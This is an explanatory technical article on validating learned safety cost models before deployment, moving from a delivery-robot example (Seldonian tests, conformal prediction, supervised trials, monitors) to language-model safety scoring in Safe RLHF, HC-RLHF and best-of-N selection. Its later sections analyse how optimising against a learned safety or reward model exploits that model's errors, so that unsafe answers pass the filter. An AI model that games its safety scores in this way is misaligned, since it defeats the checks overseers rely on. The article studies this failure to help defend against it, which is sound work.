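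Under one condition that Kim and colleagues give, recovering the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must lower each expert's reward. That means 4 policies for the simple robot and 10,000 for a system with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Their algorithm also needs an environment or a simulator, because it repeatedly trains new policies against candidate constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns a distribution over possible constraints, which can at least show that several remain plausible.

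Supervisors' takeovers can mislead these methods in the opposite direction. If nobody marks the takeover in the stopped run, the log seems to show an expert driving at full speed to within 3 meters of a person, and the method will treat this as permitted.

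## How can a cost model be validated before a policy is deployed?

Imagined accidents and inferred constraints rely on assumptions where the log has no data, so designers still need evidence about the policy they plan to deploy. Some checks use only the log, and the best of these can test a policy that stays inside the log's support. Designers need new information to test a policy that goes outside it.

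### Held-out error

Holding back part of the log shows how well a cost model predicts new data from the behavior policy. This can reveal overfitting and coding mistakes. It also limits the error for a new policy if the ratio of the two policies' occupancies never exceeds some number $M$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\big|\hat c-c\big|\le M\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_b}}\big|\hat c-c\big|.$$

For "fast only when clear", $M$ is 2, so an average error of 0.003 under the old controller means the policy's predicted cost is off by at most 0.006. For "always fast", $M$ is infinite, so the held-out error doesn't limit how far off the predicted cost could be.

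A stricter test removes a whole region from the training data, such as every crossing at night, and checks whether the model can predict the costs there. Success shows that the model can extrapolate across a gap the analyst chose. The log's real gap may be harder, because someone probably avoided those actions for a reason. The robot's additive model can't be tested this way, since it needs all three logged cells to fit its three coefficients.

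### Scoring a policy with a critic

Evaluating a policy with the critic used to train it is circular, because training moved the policy toward actions that score highly under that critic. A second critic trained on the same log may not be an independent check, because it may repeat the first one's errors.

In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) studied how to adapt a trained policy to new goals. One of their comparison policies, Critic-Greedy, always takes the action its critic rates highest. They scored it with that original critic and with a held-out critic, which used a different random seed and data split. These critics estimate return instead of cost, so the dangerous error is an overestimate. They counted an action as risky if the held-out critic rated it below the 10th percentile of logged actions.

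| Policy | Value by original critic | Value by held-out critic | Highest share of risky actions | Actions with under 0.1% probability under the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 0.013 | 0.031 | 7.4% | 0.2% |
| Critic-Greedy | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0% | 99.9% |

The held-out critic still scores Critic-Greedy higher and classifies none of its actions as risky, although the actor would almost never take them. Critic-Greedy might be better, or both critics might extrapolate in the same way, as resampled copies of the robot's additive model do.

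Hossain and colleagues report no simulator runs of Critic-Greedy, but they ran a milder related method that shifts the actor's choices toward higher estimated values. It beat the actor on 3 of 12 combinations of task and goal and fell more than 100 points below it on 7. They attribute the failures to shifts away from the logged data, after which some simulated robots' runs ended early.

### A separate safety test

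A better test uses recorded costs instead of a critic's estimates. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose a framework that they call Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user of the algorithm chooses a measure of undesirable behavior and the largest acceptable probability $\delta$ of getting a solution that violates the limit on it. The algorithm's designer has to ensure that it respects those choices. The algorithm follows these steps:

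1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to select one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's undesirable behavior.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The algorithm selects the candidate policy without using the second part of the data, which is reserved for testing. It therefore needs a valid bound for only that policy, and selection can't favor policies whose bounds happen to be too low. Users lose this protection if they repeatedly test new candidates on the same data without correcting for the number of attempts.

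Suppose the robot's designers use half the log for the safety test, and that half contains exactly half of each kind of crossing and incident. The importance-weighted cost of "fast only when clear" is 0.026. Student's *t*-test gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.041, which is below 0.05, so the policy passes. That test relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful when the test data contain only nine relevant incidents. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but gives a bound of about 0.14, and the designers would need about 10,400 test crossings to bring that below 0.05.

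The policy "always fast" would pass the same *t*-test, with an upper bound of 0.029, because importance weighting gives unsupported crossings a cost of zero. To prevent this, designers can assign the largest possible cost to the missing 20 percent of crossings. The bound then rises to 0.229 and the policy fails. The recorded costs also have to be correct, since an incident missing from the log can't raise the bound.

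Thomas and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning version on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose insulin doses before meals, and the undesirable behavior was an increase in low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased it, even though the reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. Its constraint compares the new policy with the initial one, so it doesn't enforce a fixed budget, and an improvement on a dangerous initial policy could still be dangerous. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, from 2025, applies the same split and test to harmful responses from language models.)

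### Conformal prediction under changed conditions

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a model's predictions so that the resulting range contains the true value with a chosen probability. In its simplest form, an analyst calculates the model's errors on held-out cases and uses a high percentile of them as the margin. The guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, provided that the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones. An analyst could apply this method to the robot's prediction of how close it will come to the nearest person.

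A new policy changes the mix of cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each held-out error a weight $w(x_i)$, the ratio of the new probability of such a case to the old one. When predicting a new case $x$, they also reserve a share

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x)}$$

for an unlimited error. They tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of airfoils, with a target of 90 percent. Ordinary margins contained the true value 90.2 percent of the time without a shift but only 82.2 percent of the time with one. The true weights restored this to 90.8 percent, and estimated weights gave 91.0 percent. Coverage varied more between trials with weighting because it reduces the effective sample size.

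The method assumes that the relationship between a case and its outcome stays the same and that every new case could have appeared in the old data. In the variant of the robot's log with two fast crowded crossings, each of those crossings has a weight of 100, and all the weights total 1,000. For another such crossing, the reserved share is $100/1100$, or about 9 percent, so a 90 percent margin can be finite but a 95 percent margin is infinite. If the log has no support for the crossing, its weight is infinite and so is the margin at any confidence level, which is correct because the log can't limit the error.

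Estimating the weights can hide that warning. In the airfoil experiment, a random forest sometimes classified a case as certain to come from the new data, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided this by keeping the estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. That was reasonable because the experiment was designed to have overlap, but with a safety log the infinite weight might be correct.

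The coverage is also an average over all cases. If 20 percent of a policy's crossings are crowded, coverage could reach 90 percent even if the ranges failed in half of the crowded ones.

Standard weighting also assumes that the new distribution is fixed in advance, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out, but a policy learned from the same log depends on that data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using data from a known safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The method limits the ratio of any action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe one. The search starts near the safe policy and moves outward only while every candidate along the way meets the risk limit, assuming the next, unseen case has the largest possible cost. With a finite limit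 on the ratio, the robot could never drive fast on a crowded street if the safe policy never did.

The guarantee holds on average and assumes a stable environment. An average risk of 0.05 could come from a procedure that selects a policy with a risk of 0.02 90% of the time and one with a risk of 0.32 the other 10%. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, instead bound the probability of selecting a policy whose risk exceeds the limit. Their guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning it holds as the amount of data approaches infinity, and it requires a fallback policy already known to be safe.

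### Labels for hypothetical cases

Designers can describe or simulate situations missing from the logs and ask experts to label them, starting with those the target policy would reach most often. For example, experts can assess a robot driving fast through a crowd without anyone having to try it.

How much this helps depends on the source of the error. Suppose the expected cost of an action is the average of a label $\ell(s')$ over the states it may lead to. The error in the estimated cost is then

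$$\hat c-c=\underbrace{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big(\hat\ell(s')-\ell(s')\big)}_{\text{wrong labels}}+\underbrace{\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,\ell(s')}_{\text{wrong transitions}}.$$

Expert labels can remove the first part of the error. If the cost model doesn't recognize an aggressive lane change, experts can label more examples without anyone performing one. Labels alone can't remove the second part, which comes from the transitions. If the robot's cost is 1 for a collision, the first part is already zero, and the second part accounts for the whole error of $-0.54$. Experts can guess how often a fast crowded crossing ends in a collision, but they would be extrapolating too.

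### Simulators

A simulator supplies transitions as well as costs, but its transitions for unlogged actions are also assumptions. Suppose one simulator reproduces the distances at which people stepped out during slow crossings and gives a collision rate of 0.60 for fast, crowded crossings. A second simulator is identical except that nine out of ten people who would have been hit by a fast robot step back before it reaches them, which lowers the rate to 0.06. Both simulators match the log of slow crossings equally well, but the policy "always fast" would pass only in the second.

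Designers can narrow the possibilities by testing parts of the simulator separately. They can measure braking on an empty track and use foam dummies to check whether the sensors detect people at high speed. They can then vary the assumptions they haven't tested, such as how people react. If the policy fails under any plausible settings, it needs more work. Otherwise, it is ready for a careful trial.

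### How many supervised trials?

Supervised trials can supply the missing transitions. If we treat the robot's other incident rates as known, "always fast" meets the budget only if the incident rate $q$ of a fast crowded crossing is at most 0.17. The number of incident-free trials needed to support this with 95 percent confidence follows from

$$(1-0.17)^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.83}\approx16.1,$$

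so 17 are enough. This is a small number because the limit is high. If the rate were really 0.60, the chance of 17 clean trials in a row would be about one in six million, and the first incident would come after fewer than two trials on average.

Even if the incident rate is 0.06, as the additive model predicts, a policy has only a 35 percent chance of passing this test by completing 17 trials without an incident. If the test instead uses 60 trials and allows up to five incidents, a policy with that rate passes 85 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.17 passes less than 5 percent of the time. Designers have to choose the number of trials and the incident limit beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

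Uncertainty in the other rates raises the number of clean trials required. The log's 8 incidents in 400 fast clear crossings are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.036. Using that rate lowers the limit on $q$ to about 0.106 and raises the required number of clean trials to 27. Each of the two bounds has 95 percent confidence, so the combined conclusion has at least 90 percent confidence.

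Testing for rare harms takes far more trials. Checking a limit of 1 harm in 10,000 crossings takes about 30,000 incident-free trials, or 300 days at 100 trials a day. If engineers then change the braking software, the old trials may no longer apply.

The trials also have to resemble deployment. Seventeen crossings on one quiet afternoon don't represent a year of crowds. If a supervisor grabs the robot before an impact, recording the trial as clean would repeat the problem of logs without accidents. Counting every takeover as an incident is cautious, but it may lead to rejecting a safe policy.

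### Collecting evaluation data under a safety limit

Collecting data to validate a cost model can itself cause harm. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) studies how to choose actions that evaluate a target policy as precisely as possible while keeping total safety close to that of a known default policy. Its method tracks a safety budget that grows when the collected runs are safer than required. The system may explore or collect the most informative data while the budget is positive, and runs the default policy when it is negative.

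A similar rule would limit how quickly the robot could try fast crowded crossings. Suppose the designers allow the expected incident rate during testing to exceed the old controller's rate of 0.022 by 10 percent. Each crossing then adds 0.0022 expected incidents to the budget. Replacing a slow crowded crossing with a fast one could use up to $1-0.05=0.95$ expected incidents, so the robot could try one in about every 430 crossings. The 17 trials would take about 7,300 crossings. The pace could increase as trials without incidents lowered the upper bound on the risk.

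Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known, so their method learns only the rewards and costs. They also prove that in some problems, even an algorithm that knows how variable the rewards are can't collect data both efficiently and safely.

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, set the limit relative to the target policy. For a single decision, the data-collecting policy $\mu$ must satisfy

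$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[c(s,a)]\le(1+\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c(s,a)]$$

in every state. With $\epsilon=0$, collecting the data is no more dangerous than running the target policy. When evaluating "always fast", however, this permits an incident rate of 0.60 on crowded streets. Chen and colleagues chose a relative limit because a fixed one may be impossible to meet.

Their method learns the data-collecting policy from offline data, so the limit is only as reliable as the costs estimated from those data. It also allows the collected data to omit actions that earn no reward, because those actions don't affect the estimated reward. They may still be dangerous, so data collected to estimate cost would have to include every costly action the target policy might take.

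### Deploying in stages

Once a trial has supported a policy, designers can introduce it gradually. The robot could start by driving fast on clear streets and in a random 12 percent of crowded crossings, the mix that meets the budget even in the worst case. Collecting 17 fast crowded crossings would take about 700 crossings in total. The random choice gives each action a known propensity, so designers can use the new log to evaluate "always fast". If they plan five stages and test each at 99 percent confidence, all five conclusions hold with at least 95 percent confidence.

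Each stage can also change the conditions for the next. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a conformal threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next because the new policy produces different trajectories. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a related shift, in which other agents respond to the new policy. Pedestrians might give a single fast robot plenty of room but stop noticing them once there are hundreds. Data from an early stage may therefore not predict the risk of full deployment.

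### Monitoring and false alarms

A deployed system can also check whether its planned action has support in the log and, if it doesn't, switch to a fallback, which for the robot is crossing slowly. The robot has to switch early enough to slow down in time, since at 4 m/s it can't stop for a person 3 meters away.

Suppose the robot runs "always fast" with a monitor that should flag crowded streets. The monitor can miss a crowded street or raise a false alarm on a clear one. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms, as these invented settings show:

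| Crowded streets missed | False alarms on clear streets | Average reward | True cost | Cost if every fast crowded crossing has an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1.83 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| 5% | 5% | 1.77 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 0.5% | 40% | 1.48 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

The first setting actually meets the budget, but designers who don't know the missing rate can't rely on that. The second stays within budget even in the worst case and loses little reward. The third is safer but loses much of the benefit of driving fast.

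False alarms become a bigger problem when unsupported situations are rare. If 1 crossing in 1,000 is unsupported, and a monitor catches 95 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, about 98 percent of its alarms will be false. Supervisors may start ignoring them. False alarms also accumulate over long runs. With a 1 percent chance per step, 63 percent of 100-step runs will have at least one. If the fallback is a sudden stop, false alarms may cause collisions.

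The monitor also preserves the gap in the log, because every time it slows the robot on a crowded street, the new log gains another slow crossing and no fast one. Designers have to schedule separate trials without the fallback to find out whether it is necessary.

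## Does the same problem arise with safety scores for language models?

Developers of language models also use learned safety costs. They collect answers to many prompts, ask people to label the harmful ones, and train a second model to predict the labels. They then use its scores to train the language model or to decide which answers to show. The terms from control carry over as follows:

| Control | Language models |
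|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Complete answer |
| Behavior policy | Whatever wrote the labeled answers, usually an earlier language model |
| Target policy | The newly trained model, or a procedure that picks one of several answers |
| Cost model | Harmfulness model trained on labeled answers |

Each episode has a single decision, as in the original robot example, so there is no bootstrapping, but extrapolation and selection still cause problems. Suppose an old assistant gave exact quantities for cooking questions but always referred medical questions to a pharmacist. The labeled answers then include exact cooking answers and vague medical ones, nearly all harmless. A harmfulness model that adds the effect of exactness to the effect of a medical topic will give a low score to an exact but wrong dose, just as the additive model did for fast crowded crossings.

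### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the language model then learns to score higher on it. If people give only one overall preference, the reward model mixes helpfulness with safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two into a reward model and a cost model and trained the language model under a cost limit. Later work usually credits that paper with this design, although *BeaverTails* (2023) had used separate reward and cost models, with an adjustable weight on cost, a few months earlier.

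Crowdworkers labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a prompt $x$ with a more harmful answer $y_w$ and a less harmful one $y_l$, the cost model $\hat c$ minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat c(x,y_w)-\hat c(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,\hat c(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,\hat c(x,y_l)\big),$$

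where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labeled harmful and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The other terms push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so zero marks the boundary.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score at most zero, but this is hard to guarantee, so they limited the average score instead, with an adjustable margin. Harmless answers have negative scores, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. If 95 percent of answers score $-4$ and the harmful 5 percent score $+20$, the average is still $-2.8$.

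The researchers repeated the procedure three times. In each round, the current language model wrote several answers to each prompt, crowdworkers labeled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on the labels. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that drew harmful answers. According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful answers on a set of evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent.

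Each new cost model learned from freshly labeled answers by the latest language model, so it had to extrapolate less. The researchers chose Alpaca-7B as their starting model partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts, which made the first log unusually informative. A log from a careful assistant would contain few harmful answers, so it would have the same weakness as a driving log without accidents.

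It also matters that people judged the final answers. The cost models classified 95.62 percent of test answers correctly in the first round, 84.54 percent in the second and 85.88 percent in the third. The test data changed between rounds, so these figures don't show that the models got worse. But a model that misclassifies about one answer in seven is poorly suited to measuring a harm rate of 2.45 percent. *BeaverTails* had used the learned cost model to measure its improvement. People's labels have errors too, since the crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.53 percent of the time.

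### What a high-confidence test bounds

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian split and test to this design. The resulting method, HC-RLHF, trains the candidate under a deliberately strict version of the cost limit, then tests the average score the cost model gives the candidate's answers.

To see what this test covers, split the candidate's true average cost into two parts:

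$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat c]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[c-\hat c].$$

The test bounds only the first part, the learned cost model's average score, and gives no information about the second, the cost model's error on the candidate's answers. Suppose 3 percent of those answers contain wrong doses, and the cost model scores them $-5$, the same as the harmless ones. The candidate then passes whether the test uses 4,000 prompts or 4 million.

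The limit is also hard to interpret. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons and leaves out the two terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful from harmless answers, so nothing in the training data makes zero the boundary between them.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, this would happen only about 4 percent of the time. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits from 0 to $-12$, HC-RLHF met all five while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Both experiments counted a model as safe if its average score from the learned cost model, on a large set of held-out data, was within the limit. The results support the statistical test, but they don't measure how often the answers were harmful.

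GPT-4's comparisons provide some outside evidence. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The comparisons don't show how many of either model's answers were harmful.

Developers can bound the rate of answers that people judge harmful by using human labels instead of the cost model's scores. As with the robot's clean crossings, if a random sample of 1,000 answers contains no harmful ones, the upper bound is about 0.3 percent. Like HC-RLHF's guarantee, this bound assumes that prompts after deployment resemble those in the test.

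### Overlap in features instead of words

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply causal inference to the labeled data. In their setup, the treatment is the prompt and two answers shown to a labeler, and the outcome is the labeler's choice. Positivity then requires every possible combination of prompt and answers to have some chance of appearing in the data.

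Overlap isn't useful for raw text because there are far too many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. A language model may give most of them a tiny positive probability, so overlap can hold in theory, but any real log will contain almost none of them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that people's ratings depend on the text only through a limited set of features, such as topic, truthfulness and tone. They call this latent sufficiency. If $z_x$ stands for the features of the prompt and $z_y$ and $z_{y'}$ for those of the two answers, latent positivity requires

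$$0<\Pr(z_x,\,z_y,\,z_{y'})<1$$

for every combination of features. If both assumptions hold, along with the usual conditions of consistent outcomes and no hidden causes, developers can predict people's preferences about a new answer from logged answers with the same features.

This is a version of the result that D'Amour and colleagues describe, in which overlap in a summary is enough. It has the same weakness, since a model has to learn the features from the log and may discard one that matters only for unlogged answers. Even if the model learns the right features, they may not occur together in the log. In the pharmacist example, the log contains exact answers and medical answers but no exact medical ones, so latent positivity fails.

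Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied a milder version of this problem with UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating. They then trained reward models on data in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees, and tested them on new pairs of answers in which the ratings had either the same correlation as in training or a negative one.

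| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on negatively correlated features falls from 64.5% to 57.8%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on data similar to the training data hardly changes, so an ordinary held-out test would miss most of the decline. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. More data could eventually have solved the problem in this experiment because all combinations remained possible, but more answers from the same assistant would not solve it in the pharmacist example.

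A second experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Its labelers judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts designed to draw harmful answers. The researchers used synthetic labels to test what would happen if the two groups of labelers swapped prompts. All three models they tried were just under 55 percent accurate on the swapped combinations when trained only on the original ones. Accuracy rose when the training data included some swapped cases. A harmlessness model trained only on prompts designed to draw harmful answers may therefore be unreliable on ordinary requests.

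### Choosing the best of many accepted answers

Developers can also use a safety score without retraining the language model. They sample $N$ answers to a prompt, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyze cases where the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

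A system that picks the highest-reward answer from those a safety model accepts can return an unsafe answer for two reasons. The first is contamination, which means that some of the accepted answers are unsafe. The second is amplification, which means that choosing by reward makes the system more likely to return one of those unsafe answers.

Suppose each sample has a probability of 0.01 of being an unsafe accepted answer that outscores every safe accepted one. A single such sample is enough to make the system return an unsafe answer, so

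$$\Pr(\text{unsafe answer returned})\ge1-(1-0.01)^N.$$

This probability is at least 0.01 with one sample, 0.10 with 10, 0.63 with 100 and 0.99 with 500. The safety model is equally accurate in all four cases.

Usually some safe answers will also have high rewards. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a sample is safe, accepted and has a reward above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same for an unsafe sample. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for every $t$,

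$$\Pr(\text{unsafe answer returned})\ge\big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N-\big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N.$$

The right side is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted answer scores above $t$ and no safe accepted answer does. If unsafe answers dominate the highest rewards, the probability of returning an unsafe answer approaches 1 as $N$ grows.

If most of the highest-reward answers are safe instead, selection can reduce the risk. Suppose 5 percent of samples are safe, accepted answers with rewards above some threshold, and 1 in 100,000 is an unsafe accepted answer above that threshold. With 100 samples, the paper's upper bound on the chance of returning an unsafe answer is 0.7 percent.

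Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these situations. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the average errors of both the safety model and the reward model shrink to zero along with the probability $\varepsilon$ of an unsafe accepted answer. Even then, drawing about $3/\varepsilon$ samples gives a 95 percent chance of at least one unsafe answer, which is 3,000 samples if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001.

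In a simulation, 2.5 percent of accepted answers were unsafe, and their reward estimates were much noisier than those of the safe answers. The system returned the accepted answer with the highest estimated reward, which was unsafe 2.3 percent of the time with one sample and 99.96 percent of the time with 8,192. When the system instead chose at random among the accepted answers, the rate stayed near its original level, so ranking by reward caused the increase.

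### Limiting the amplification

The remedy that Wachi and colleagues study is to limit how far selection can change the distribution of accepted answers. Let $\pi_0$ be that distribution before ranking and $\pi$ the distribution of returned answers. Their coverage coefficient is

$$K=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

$K$ equals 1 if the system picks an accepted answer at random, and it rises as the system concentrates on fewer answers. $K$ is also the average squared importance weight, so reweighting 1,000 accepted answers with $K=5$ leaves an effective sample size of about 200.

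If a share $p_0$ of the accepted answers is unsafe, the probability $p$ of returning an unsafe one satisfies

$$|p-p_0|\le\sqrt{(K-1)\,p_0\,(1-p_0)}.$$

The bound holds because $p-p_0$ is the covariance, under $\pi_0$, between an answer's weight $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ and whether it is unsafe. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{K-1}$ and $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$.

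With 1 percent contamination and a coefficient of 5, the bound allows

$$p\le0.01+\sqrt{4\times0.01\times0.99}\approx0.21.$$

Selection could therefore raise the risk from 1 percent to about 21 percent. The bound is tight. A policy reaches it with a coefficient of about 5 if it puts 21 percent of its probability on unsafe answers and keeps the relative proportions within the safe and unsafe groups unchanged. Picking the highest-reward answer among $n$ accepted answers, with no ties, has a coefficient of $n^2/(2n-1)$, which is about 5 for 10 answers and 50 for 100.

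Wachi and colleagues' own method picks an answer at random, giving more weight to answers whose rewards are further above a cutoff. Its coefficient is at most $1+R/\beta$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards after clipping and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method limits the concentration of weight on a few answers. With $R=4$ and $\beta=1$, the limit is 5, regardless of how many answers the system samples.

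None of this lowers $p_0$, which depends on the safety model. Wachi and colleagues bound $p_0$ by $e^2/(b^2q)$, where $e$ is the safety model's root-mean-square error, $b$ is the score needed for acceptance and $q$ is the share of answers accepted. An error of 0.1, a threshold of 0.95 and an acceptance rate of one half would limit contamination to 2.2 percent. However, $e$ has to be the error on answers from the language model in use, which may be much larger than the safety model's error on its training data.

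### How large is the effect in real models?

Wachi and colleagues tested the theory on 714 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. They sampled 256 answers to each request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard 3. They then ranked the remaining answers with either Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, or Skywork, a newer reward model from another developer. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark provided the ground truth for which answers were unsafe.

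| Reward model | Unsafe with 1 sample | Unsafe with 256 samples | No safe answer accepted | Unsafe answer outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the result for 256 samples by cause. The system returned unsafe answers about 50% more often than with a single sample when it used Beaver, but less often when it used Skywork. The candidates, the filter and the safety labels were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the two models rank safe and unsafe answers.

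Beaver's training may explain its ranking, though the experiment didn't test this. Dai and colleagues trained it on helpfulness alone, and in their example a complete answer to a request for help with murder counts as more helpful than a refusal. With a reward model like this, preventing harm depends entirely on the safety model.

Limiting the coefficient kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to that of a random accepted answer. This helped with Beaver, but with Skywork it raised the rate from 6.8 to 8.7 percent because it also limited a selection that favored safe answers. Even with Beaver, contamination mattered more than amplification, since 9.1 percent of answers were unsafe before any ranking by reward. These rates don't apply to ordinary use because all the prompts were harmful requests, and the HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes.

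### Do uncertainty estimates help?

Several papers from 2026 add uncertainty estimates to learned scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a range of ratings for each answer and adjusts the ranges with conformal prediction. In the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the ratings measure the severity of harm. On the half of the test answers with the narrowest ranges, the model's mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best competing method.

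The ranges therefore identify reliable scores well on familiar data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable if the answers shift severely during training, and they leave broader tests of language-model training to future work.

Their method also isn't pessimistic. During training, it multiplies how far an answer's score is above or below average by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

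where the noise variance grows with the width of the range. If the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4, the factor is 0.2. An uncertain answer that scores 2 points above average then counts as only 0.4 above, which reduces the incentive to exploit errors. But an uncertain answer that scores 2 points below average because it looks harmful also counts as only 0.4 below, so the language model has less reason to avoid it.

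Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic rule instead. For a cost, with the sign reversed, it replaces the uncertain score with

$$\tilde c=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\hat c/\beta}\big].$$

A large $\beta$ gives roughly the average of an ensemble's scores, and a very small one gives the highest score. Suppose eight of ten cost models score an answer at $-2$ and the other two at $+3$. Their average, $-1$, would meet a limit of zero, but with $\beta=1$ the rule gives about 1.4, so the answer fails. Like other ensemble methods, the rule misses mistakes that all the models share. Hahami and colleagues stress that the result is only as good as the uncertainty estimate.

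In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) add pessimism to a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. They train several language models on separate parts of the data and favor answers that have high probability under all of them. When the sets of prompts and answers are finite, their guarantee requires the data to cover only the comparison policy well. But the guarantee treats every answer as a separate action, and a real log covers very few of the possible texts. The guarantee also concerns preferences, and the method doesn't enforce a cost limit.

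Other methods keep the learned cost model and change the limit on its scores. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, so that an average can't hide rare high costs. They report better harmlessness than Safe RLHF, including on prompts outside the training data. Their measure adds up the improvements and ignores any part of the distribution that gets worse. If 99 percent of costs fell from $-1$ to $-3$ while the highest 1 percent rose from 5 to 50, it would record a large improvement. They acknowledge that their measure alone doesn't prove the new distribution is safer throughout.

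In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of the learned cost from the reward when ranking sampled answers. They choose the multiple on a small set of prompts so that the average learned cost meets the limit. They take the cost model as given, and they warn that the method may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and users' prompts.

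### Where the analogy with control breaks down

Language models are easier to check than robots in some ways. Hahami and colleagues point out that text generation has deterministic transitions, because adding a word to an answer always produces the same longer answer. Errors in a harmfulness score therefore come from wrong labels rather than wrong transitions, and better labels can correct them. Developers can also let a new model write thousands of answers and have people label them before any user sees one. The robot's designers can observe a fast crossing through a crowd only if someone makes that crossing.

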